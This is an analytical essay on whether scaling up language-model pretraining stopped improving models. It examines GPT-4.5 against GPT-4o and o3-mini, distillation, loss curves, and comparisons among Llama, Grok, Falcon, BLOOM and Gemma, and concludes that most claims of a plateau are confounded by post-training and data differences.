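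Much of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. A model gives some probability to almost any answer. If the right one comes up once in a million attempts, 256 attempts will find it about 0.03 percent of the time, and in practice nobody would say the model can solve the problem. Training that raises the rate to one in two has created a useful ability, even if the model could technically produce the answer before.

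Pretraining scale matters on either view. If Yue and colleagues are right, a large base model with poor post-training may have abilities that its released version rarely shows. If their critics are right, a stronger base model still gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from and more skills to combine. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, base models with higher pass@k generally also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. Sampling a base model many times can therefore give a rough forecast of its potential, provided lucky guesses are unlikely.

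### Distillation as a hidden benefit of scale

Distillation breaks an assumption behind all of these experiments, which is that a base model's pretraining affects only the models built on it. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce answers or reasoning written by a strong model (the teacher). The student therefore benefits from the teacher's pretraining as well as its own.

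Suppose the large base with the new recipe, which scores 76, generates training data for the small one and raises its score from 65 to 71. Anyone who compares the two released models sees a gap of 5 points and may conclude that ten times the pretraining compute is worth 5 points. The gap would have been 11 points without the large model's data, which passed some of the benefit of its pretraining to the small model.

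Estimates of efficiency have the same problem, because the student's listed training compute leaves out the teacher's pretraining. A regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues would therefore attribute the extra 6 points to the skill of the student's developer. A developer can also use one teacher to train many students, or leave the teacher unreleased because it costs too much to run. A very large pretraining run might then be worthwhile even if the public never sees the model.

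*How2Everything* fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on 73,000 judgments by GPT-5 to make a cheap judge of model-written procedures. On 200 procedures also marked by people, the small judge agreed with the human majority 80.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 83.0 percent of the time. With 200 examples, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. But judging procedures is a narrow task, so this result doesn't show that the two models are nearly equal in general.

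Good solutions from outside sources can also teach a small model things that reinforcement learning alone doesn't. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone, with about 23 correct solutions to each problem, gave a 1-billion-parameter model higher pass@8 and pass@32 on word problems than reinforcement learning did. They note that this many good solutions usually must come from expensive human work or a frontier model. The benefit of outside solutions fits Wang and Heckel's finding that DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead when other models received the same further training.

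Distillation may even hide the effect of scale within one model family. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, post-trained Qwen3 models with about 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 41.8, 36.6, 38.8 and 41.2 percent on the held-out problems, so the largest did no better than the smallest. On the same problems, the scores of Qwen2.5 base models given matched reinforcement learning rose from 18.2 percent at 3 billion parameters to 54.0 percent at 32 billion. If the smaller Qwen3 models were trained on a larger one's answers, that would help explain why their scores differ so little. A limit on answer length could also narrow the differences by cutting off models that reason at length.

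A developer could measure the teacher's contribution by post-training the small base model twice, once on the teacher's answers and once on answers from people or from the small model itself. The difference between the two scores would come partly from the large teacher model's pretraining and partly from its post-training. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial model because they don't know which of its training examples another model wrote.

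## GPT-4.5 and the claim that pretraining had stopped paying

Outsiders can't post-train a commercial model, so they have to argue from the combinations of base model and post-training recipe that its developer releases. The best-known argument of this kind is about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI launched in February 2025 as its largest model yet. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, beat it at competition mathematics, science questions and software repair, and many people concluded that more pretraining no longer helped.

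### From Orion to the launch

The doubts began before the launch. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Headlines soon declared scaling dead, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But the people disappointed by Orion were judging the whole model, so the cause could have been its pretraining, its post-training or both.

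OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company described two ways to make models more capable. One was pretraining, which it called unsupervised learning, and the other was teaching models to reason before they answer. GPT-4.5 was an example of the first and o3-mini of the second. OpenAI published these scores, in percent, with o3-mini at its high reasoning setting:

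| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1 | 74.4 | not given |

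GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by 3.6 to 27.4 points. It lost to o3-mini on three tests and won on two. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 percent correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, 47 percent for o1 and 15 percent for o3-mini.

Ordinary users would have noticed less of a difference. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answer to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the kind of request. GPT-4.5 also cost far more than GPT-4o. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about large computing systems, lists its price as $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, which was 15 and 10 times as much.

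Lockwood called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped talking about superintelligence arriving imminently soon after the model's release. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

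The timing of its release made GPT-4.5 look worse. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. People were comparing GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, with a trend that reasoning training had recently made steeper.

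### How much compute GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, but its staff have described the intended increase. In a podcast quoted by Lockwood, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says they were aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough. Another speaker says each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase. Half a step is therefore tenfold, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one.

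One outside guess is that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for about three months on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of that, so the total would be

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This agrees with the intended tenfold jump. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. You estimates that one H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, so the GPT-4.5 cluster would then have had about 12 times the capacity of GPT-4's.

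If this estimate is right, about two thirds of GPT-4.5's shortfall in the regression by Mertens and colleagues disappears, because they assumed a far higher figure.

A GPT-5 that followed the naming convention would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

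Epoch AI attributes the reversal to reasoning training, which let developers spend roughly a tenth as much on pretraining. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining could, with reasoning training added, achieve what had previously taken $200 million, although Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million. The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was running more experiments even as its final run shrank.

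If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, GPT-5's success shows how much post-training had improved, but not what the same post-training would have done for a larger base model.

### Which comparisons are fair?

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are the most closely matched pair. Neither model reasons at length before it answers, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.5 with supervised fine-tuning and preference training "like those used for GPT‑4o". But OpenAI also added new techniques, including ways to train large models on data derived from smaller ones. If those techniques worked well, they account for part of GPT-4.5's lead. OpenAI credits the model's pretraining gains to better architecture and optimization as well as to more compute and data.

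GPT-4.5 may also have used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. It used about ten times as much as GPT-4, but GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, when OpenAI had more and faster chips. If GPT-4o used three or four times as much compute as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4o, which would make its 18-point gain on GPQA more impressive.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 gives a clearer difference in compute but a worse match in post-training. GPT-4 was post-trained with methods from early 2023, which OpenAI then spent two years improving. The comparison therefore probably makes scale look more valuable than it was.

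Comparisons with o1, o3-mini and o3 have the opposite problem, since those models had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not. o3-mini's wins were on the kinds of tasks that reasoning training usually targets, in which a program can check the answer. It lost badly on SimpleQA, where long reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Someone who looked only at SimpleQA might have concluded that reasoning models were the dead end. The two programming tests also gave opposite results, with o3-mini leading by 23 points on SWE-bench and GPT-4.5 leading by almost 22 on SWE-Lancer.

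To find out what the extra pretraining was worth under the new recipe, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-4.5 reasoning training too, and it never released such a model. The capability scores that Kaplan published in December 2026 show where the gap is:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's base, or one very close to it | 127 | 142.5 (o1), 149 (o3) |
| GPT-4.5's base | 137 | never released |

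In the left-hand column, the better base adds 10 points. In the top row, reasoning training and the longer answers that came with it add 22 points by the time of o3. GPT-4.5 trails o3 by 12 points, so it would have overtaken o3 if reasoning training had added a little more than half as many points as it added to GPT-4o's base. With the same 22-point gain, it would have scored 159.

Nobody knows whether GPT-4.5 would have gained that much. Xiaomi's larger model gained about five sixths as much from reinforcement learning as its smaller one, and a similar ratio would be more than enough here. But in other experiments the gain depended heavily on the mid-training data. Still, the projection shows that GPT-4.5's loss to o3 isn't evidence against its pretraining, because a base model 10 points better would also have lost.

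### GPT-4.5's place in the loss data

Loss figures that OpenAI published 21 months after the launch confirm that GPT-4.5 had the better base model, with a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The models OpenAI sold later, from o3 to GPT-5.2, were better than GPT-4.5 even though their base models were worse.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper and no floor on the loss, ten times GPT-4's compute should have lowered the loss from 0.91 to about 0.81. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, only a third of the way there. On those assumptions, that improvement would have taken about twice GPT-4's compute, and sceptics could reasonably cite this as evidence that returns had dropped.

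That conclusion assumes that the loss has no floor. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, then GPT-4 had 0.31 of avoidable loss, and ten times the compute should have reduced it by 11 percent, to 0.276. Adding back the floor gives 0.876, exactly GPT-4.5's loss. The tokenizer also changed after GPT-4, and a 5 percent correction for that would put GPT-4.5's loss at about 0.83, most of the way to the original prediction.

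The loss figures show that GPT-4.5's base model was better, but not whether it improved as much as it should have. OpenAI's staff seem to have thought it did. One speaker Lockwood quotes says that a defining feature of the GPT models is that developers can predict the loss, and that a lower loss brings more intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. It is therefore wrong to call GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", because scaling laws predict loss, and a model can follow them perfectly and still disappoint its users.

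The same podcast contains a better reason to worry about returns. One speaker said that OpenAI was limited mainly by compute up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards it was "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. A developer that runs out of good text gets less from each additional chip. Lockwood took the remark as an admission that more GPUs no longer bring a proportional increase in quality. The speakers expected to make up for the shortage by combining many small improvements in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there", and saw no reason to predict that progress would stall. Five improvements of 15 percent each would about double what a model learns from the same data.

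### Why didn't OpenAI train it further?

OpenAI had just paid for GPT-4.5, its most expensive model yet. Sceptics reasonably ask why the company didn't give it reasoning training if that could have made it the best model in the world.

The question applies to ordinary post-training too. Post-training alone had made GPT-4 much better since its release. If OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 all of those improvements, the extra compute added little beyond them. If it didn't, the company presumably thought the model wasn't worth the effort. Sceptics argue that either way, the people who knew most about GPT-4.5 behaved as if they were disappointed in it.

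The comparison with GPT-4o roughly measures the first possibility, and the extra pretraining added 7 points on SWE-bench, 18 on GPQA and 27 on AIME. Some of those gains are modest for the money, but they aren't negligible. The second possibility is true for reasoning training, and its implications depend on why OpenAI held back.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI would have spent more on collecting data and on the trial and error needed to make new methods work on so large a model than on the final training run. The cost of that run can't have been the obstacle, since post-training was cheap compared with pretraining, which OpenAI had already paid for. A smaller model promised quicker gains at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding.

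OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and Transformer cites an estimate that answering users' requests took 44 percent of its compute. That left the equivalent of about 280,000 GPUs for everything else. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months, which You says "would be pretty irresponsible". The shortage better explains why OpenAI didn't train an even larger model than why it neglected GPT-4.5, which was already pretrained. But lengthy reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5 would have competed for the same chips.

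Memory was another constraint. One outside estimate based on GPT-4.5's compute suggests it has 7 trillion parameters, which would take up 7 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips holds about 1.5 terabytes, so the model would have to be split across at least five servers, which makes generating long answers slow. Nvidia's next design, which was only starting to arrive in large numbers in 2025, connects 72 chips with a total of 13.7 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model in one rack.

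OpenAI's statements fit this account. At the launch, OpenAI wrote that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation" for reasoning, and that pretraining and reasoning would complement each other. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, later said that pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. This is weak evidence, since both had reasons to be optimistic in public, but a company can expect a method to work and still choose to invest in a cheaper one first.

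#### Cost and speed as limits of scale

Sceptics can accept all of that and still say it proves their point. If a model is too expensive to experiment on and too slow to reason with, those are real drawbacks of making models larger.

They're right about early 2025. A chain of reasoning of 20,000 tokens would have cost a customer $3 at GPT-4.5's price and 30 cents at GPT-4o's. Few people would have paid ten times as much for each answer unless it was far better. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o and that it might stop offering the model to developers.

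But these costs change as hardware and methods improve, so they determine when a larger model becomes worthwhile, which may be soon. They also don't measure how capable that model would be. Someone who believes that more pretraining no longer improves models expects the expensive model with reasoning training to be no better than the cheap one, and OpenAI's decision not to build it doesn't show that they are right.

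#### Did the gains shrink in practice?

A further objection is that loss can keep falling as predicted while the improvements people care about get smaller. A model trained on ever more football results would get better only at predicting football results. By 2024, developers had already used most of the best writing, and perhaps what they added after that was worth less. GPT-4.5 did not astonish people as GPT-4 had after GPT-3.5, and researchers did not need new benchmarks to measure what it could do, as they had for GPT-4.

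Defenders of scaling answer that GPT-4.5 made a large practical gain, solving about ten times as many SWE-bench problems as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 38.0 percent, so a tenfold gain would put GPT-4 at about 4 percent. But GPT-4o had already scored 30.7 percent, almost four fifths of the way from GPT-4's score to GPT-4.5's, with a base model whose loss was nearly the same as GPT-4's. Better post-training and better harnesses probably explain most of the rise.

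The GPT-4o comparison is a better reply. On GPQA, GPT-4.5 got 28.6 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-4o 46.4 percent, so the newer model made 38 percent fewer errors with similar post-training. That is a substantial gain, but it doesn't show that the gain was as large as earlier ones. Benchmarks don't stay useful across enough generations of models to settle the question. GPT-3.5 was close to guessing on many of the tests that separate GPT-4o from GPT-4.5, and later models have nearly perfect scores on some of them.

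### GPT-5.5 as a near-experiment

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gives a rough idea of what a base like GPT-4.5's can do with newer post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the two models' bases score similarly on OpenAI's code. If the bases are about equally good, the difference between the finished models comes mostly from 14 months of progress in post-training and everything else that happens after pretraining.

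That difference is very large. *GPT-5.5 Released*, a post from a company that sells access to the model, reports that GPT-5.5 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index and scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is newer than GPT-4.5, so the two models have no shared score to compare. But GPT-4.5 did not lead the field even when it was new, while GPT-5.5, with a similar loss, led it more than a year later. The weak results of February 2025 therefore don't seem to have come from a limit on what a base model with that loss can support.

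The comparison has some serious flaws. The similar losses were read off a chart and cover only code. GPT-4.5 was a very large model with broad knowledge, so the two base models could have similar losses on code and still differ greatly on everything else.

The models also differ in design. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a fifteenth and a fifth of GPT-4.5's prices. Newer chips and a lower profit margin could explain some of that, but GPT-5.5 probably also uses far fewer parameters per token. If so, OpenAI reached the same loss with a smaller model by improving its data and methods, and GPT-5.5's success is partly due to pretraining research, but not to pretraining scale.

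GPT-5.5 also reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-4.5 answered immediately. Analyses of earlier reasoning models suggest that longer outputs could account for between half and most of the improvement. Running GPT-5.5 at its lowest reasoning setting would remove part of this difference. The harness has changed too. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. By 2026 OpenAI had improved post-training and the harness together.

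It isn't clear how new GPT-5.5's base was. The reseller's post calls it the first base OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5, and describes GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as further post-training of one older base. OpenAI's losses don't fit this account well, because they begin to improve with GPT-5.3. OpenAI may have continued pretraining the older base in between, or the post may be wrong.

Even with these flaws, GPT-5.5 is evidence that a base of GPT-4.5's quality could do more than GPT-4.5 had shown. It is much weaker evidence about whether a larger base would do better than a smaller one. GPT-5.2 was also a strong model, though its base predicted code no better than GPT-4's, so a good post-training recipe can evidently do a great deal with either a larger or a smaller base.

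### What the case means for the three plateau claims

Developers did stop increasing pretraining compute for a while, and the case supports this plateau claim more clearly than the others. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and You's forecast was that no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP would happen before 2027. At OpenAI the pause seems to have ended in 2026. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a run as long as GPT-4.5's would have used about 2.5 times as much compute. That would match Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a third as much compute as GPT-4.5, if the outside estimate of its total is right.

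The claim that more pretraining wasn't worth the price was probably true for OpenAI in early 2025. Reasoning training gave larger gains for far less money, and customers had little reason to pay ten times as much for GPT-4.5 when testers preferred it only about six times out of ten. By April 2026, OpenAI was selling a model with a similar loss at a fifth of GPT-4.5's output price, so the claim no longer held for a base model of that quality, though it may still have held for one ten times larger.

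GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test that OpenAI published, with similar post-training, which refutes the strong claim that more pretraining no longer makes models better. Whether the returns were smaller than earlier trends predicted is still open. The loss figures are consistent with either answer, and the remark about being short of data is a reason to take the possibility of smaller returns seriously. OpenAI could get much closer to an answer by giving the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same modern reasoning training, tuned with equal effort, and publishing both sets of scores.

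## Llama, Grok and Falcon: other comparisons behind plateau claims

GPT-4.5 is the best-known large model cited as proof that scale had stopped working, but people have made similar arguments about Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon. For each case, we need to know what people compared, what differed besides pretraining scale, and whether a matched comparison exists. We call a case confounded if differences after pretraining can account for the larger model's poor results, not confounded if the base models show the same result, and undetermined if there isn't enough public evidence to decide.

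### Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B

Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, described it as performing about as well as Llama 3.1 405B at a fraction of the serving cost. If a model can match one almost six times its size, the larger model's extra pretraining looks wasted.

The model card, Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, also gives scores for the 70-billion-parameter model of the 405B's own generation:

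| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MBPP EvalPlus (programming) | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
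| BFCL v2 (using tools) | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |

The 405B outscores the 70B of its own generation on all nine tests, by an average of 4.1 points. Against the newer 70B, it scores higher on six tests and lower on three, and its average lead falls to 0.5 points. The 405B didn't change, so the lead shrank only because Meta made a better 70B.

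Better post-training is the most likely reason Llama 3.3 improved on its predecessor, although the model card doesn't explain the improvement. The two models have the same MMLU score, but Llama 3.3 scored 9.0 points higher on MATH, 7.9 higher on HumanEval and 4.6 higher on IFEval. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that post-training adds little on knowledge tests and a lot on hard mathematics and instruction following, so we'd expect this pattern from a new post-training recipe on a similar base model. A much better base model would probably have raised the knowledge scores too.

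Meta chose the post-training recipe for Llama 3 405B partly because it was easy to run at that size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a "relatively simple" combination of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and rejection sampling, in which the developer samples several answers and trains on the best. Meta avoided more complex reinforcement learning because it tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

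The two Llama 3.1 models, the 70B and the 405B, are the closest to a matched pair. If Meta trained them on equal numbers of tokens, the 405B used about 5.8 times as much pretraining compute. It made 18 percent fewer errors than the 70B on MATH and 21 percent fewer on MMLU-Pro. To complete the comparison, Meta would have to give the 405B the newer recipe as well. Ai2's Tülu 3 version beat Meta's own on many benchmarks, which suggests that the base model had room to improve.

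Even with older post-training, the 405B leads the new 70B by 2.6 points on MMLU and 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. The 70B's fine-tuning data also includes over 25 million synthetic examples. If the 405B wrote some of them, the 70B gained part of the benefit of the larger model's pretraining through distillation.

This case is confounded as evidence that pretraining scale had stopped helping, but the confound doesn't affect Meta's claim about serving cost. A customer who mainly needed a model to do mathematics and follow instructions had good reason to choose the 70B.

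### Llama 4 and Behemoth

The models Meta released in its next generation, Llama 4, were not a step up in pretraining compute, though they disappointed many people in 2025 and some took them as another failure of scale. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, while Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick each use only 17 billion. Meta would have had to train either model on about 24 times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B to use the same compute. Any disappointment with their performance is therefore very little evidence of what more compute would have done.

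Behemoth was Meta's real attempt at greater scale, and Meta never released it. There are at least three possible reasons, and only the first would support a plateau claim. Returns to pretraining may have fallen, so that a sound training run brought too little improvement. The run may have been faulty, for example because of bad data or unstable training. Or the base model may have been good and the post-training poor.

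Behemoth's training loss would help to separate these explanations. If the loss matched the prediction from smaller runs, the post-training may have been at fault, or lower loss may not have brought useful abilities. If the loss suddenly departed from the prediction partway through, that would suggest a fault in the run. If it was slightly worse than predicted throughout, returns may have fallen, although a flaw in the data from the beginning could produce the same pattern.

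The success of Muse Spark, which Meta released in 2026 to replace Llama 4, can't settle whether Llama 4 is evidence of a plateau in pretraining. A new generation usually brings new data, a new architecture and new post-training all at once. Even a careful estimate that the new methods need, say, a tenth of the compute to equal Maverick would only measure efficiency. It wouldn't show whether another tenfold increase in compute now brings less improvement than it used to.

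### Grok 4 and Marcus's failed experiments

xAI tried to catch up with its rivals by building very large clusters of chips. According to Transformer, it pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet people didn't judge the result markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The amount of compute used in xAI's largest training run is uncertain. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Transformer considers dubious, and other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 used about 3 × 10²⁶, so xAI's largest run could have used about three times as much compute or only a third as much. A high total wouldn't necessarily mean high pretraining scale, because the total can include reinforcement learning.

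Even if the highest estimate were right, this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of scale, because the models came from different companies, with different data, algorithms and post-training. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". If xAI's methods were five times less efficient, training with 10²⁷ FLOP would have produced the same result as 2 × 10²⁶ at another company. Differences of that size are common, judging by the regressions of Mertens and colleagues.

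A company can also gain a lot from scale without overtaking its competitors. To measure how much xAI gained, we would give the base models of Grok 4 and an earlier Grok the same post-training, then compare the results. Nobody has published that comparison, so the evidence from Grok 4 is inconclusive too.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a much firmer conclusion in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026). He wrote that Meta's latest model was "good but not great". In the same week, Musk had conceded that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from its foundations. Marcus called these "two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history" and concluded, "So much for pure scaling". He thinks the field should turn to world models, which represent how the world works, and to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks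 with explicit rules.

Marcus is right on one point, that money and chips apparently weren't enough to get two of the world's richest men the best model. This supports the claim in his title, that scaling is not all you need. It also suggests that compute wasn't what Meta and xAI lacked most, and that some of their money would have been better spent on something else.

A disappointing large model may still be much better than a smaller version would have been, so it doesn't show that more pretraining no longer improves models. To test that, we would need to know how a smaller model from the same company did with the same data and post-training. Marcus doesn't give that comparison, or any scores or compute figures.

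Musk's concession weakens the case against scaling, because if xAI built its models badly, they are a poor guide to what a competent developer could do with the same compute. Meta and xAI also trailed OpenAI and other companies that were scaling up too. The post doesn't compare scaling with world models or neurosymbolic systems, so we can't tell whether those would have made better use of the money.

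### Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), criticizes laws that treat a model as risky once its training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP. Hooker argues that if small models often beat large ones, compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Her examples include Llama 3 8B, which she says "easily" outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. The same examples appear in DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (Hooker, 2025).

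Parameter counts exaggerate the differences in pretraining compute between these models. Falcon 180B has 22.5 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on only 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama. Training Falcon therefore took about 5 times as much compute.

Ruan and colleagues list scores for both base models under standardized test protocols. The last column gives a rough estimate of the score at Falcon's compute, read off a line drawn through the Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

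| Test | Llama 3 8B base | Falcon 180B base | Llama 3 line at Falcon's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.5 | 69.6 | 76.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 82.0 | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.1 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| XWinograd (a similar test) | 80.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 44.0 | 45.2 | 45.2 |

Falcon wins all five, so these base models show no reversal. If the finished Llama 3 8B is better at such tasks, most of its advantage must come from Meta's post-training.

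Programming may be an exception. On HumanEval, Ruan and colleagues report 38.4 percent for the Llama base model, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports 35.4 percent for Falcon. The two figures come from different test set-ups, and only 3 percent of Falcon's pretraining data was code.

The test format could also favor either the larger or the smaller model. Listing the answer options in the prompt of a science test raised Falcon 180B's score from 63.7 to 83.5 percent but lowered Falcon 7B's from 44.5 to 27.4 percent. Comparing a large model's score without the list to a small model's best score will therefore underrate the large model.

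The claim that an 8-billion-parameter model overtook Falcon is confounded on the five shared tests. But the MMLU row also shows a weakness in Falcon's pretraining. Falcon is 6.6 points below the Llama 3 line, so it used about three times as much compute as Llama 3 would have needed for the same score. Falcon is above the line on HellaSwag and Winogrande. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* suggests that Falcon did worse on MMLU because its data came mostly from the web and included less of the technical material that MMLU covers.

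Yi-34B, a base model from another company, used about a sixth of Falcon's compute but scored 76.4 on MMLU, almost 7 points more than Falcon. It scored lower than Falcon on HellaSwag, Winogrande and XWinograd, so which model does better depends on the test. Post-training played no part in these results, because both are base models.

### Pretraining data as a separate confound

Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, used about two thirds of BLOOM's compute, yet its base model outscores BLOOM's on all seven benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues report. The scores are 66.0 to 30.9 on MMLU, 82.5 to 76.4 on HellaSwag and 33.5 to 12.2 on HumanEval. Part of the MMLU gap may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to favor newer models. This is less of a concern for HellaSwag, because testers score it by the probability the model assigns to each continuation.

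BLOOM's developers also divided their compute badly, by later standards. They trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, a tenth of the Chinchilla paper's recommendation. That paper's fitted formula shows how much this should have mattered:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. It gives a loss of 1.99 for BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, and 1.98 for Gemma, with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. So if the two models had trained on equally good data with equally good methods, they should have been about equal. Gemma probably won because its data and methods were better. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* likewise attributes BLOOM's weak results to its heavily multilingual data and an extra normalization layer in the network. Data in dozens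 of languages is useful to people who speak them, but it doesn't help much on tests in English.

Post-training can't explain the reversal between Gemma and BLOOM, because neither base model had any. The reversal still isn't evidence that scale doesn't help, because the two models also differ in the quality and mixture of their pretraining data. Equal post-training would not remove that confound, so a researcher who gave both models the same recipe would probably still find that the one trained with less compute performs better.

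#### How much better data can be worth

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contribution of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimizer, learning rates and so on) and a public text dataset. They then trained models that combined recipes and data from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Comparing the models by loss would have been unfair because their training data varied, so they scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

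At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of improvements in model design had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent, and a statistical model that added them accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 3.5-fold every two years on average. Better data alone would account for about 2.3-fold over two years. BLOOM, released in 2022, had only 1.5 times as much compute as Gemma, released in 2024, so ordinary progress in data would have been enough to put Gemma ahead despite its smaller compute.

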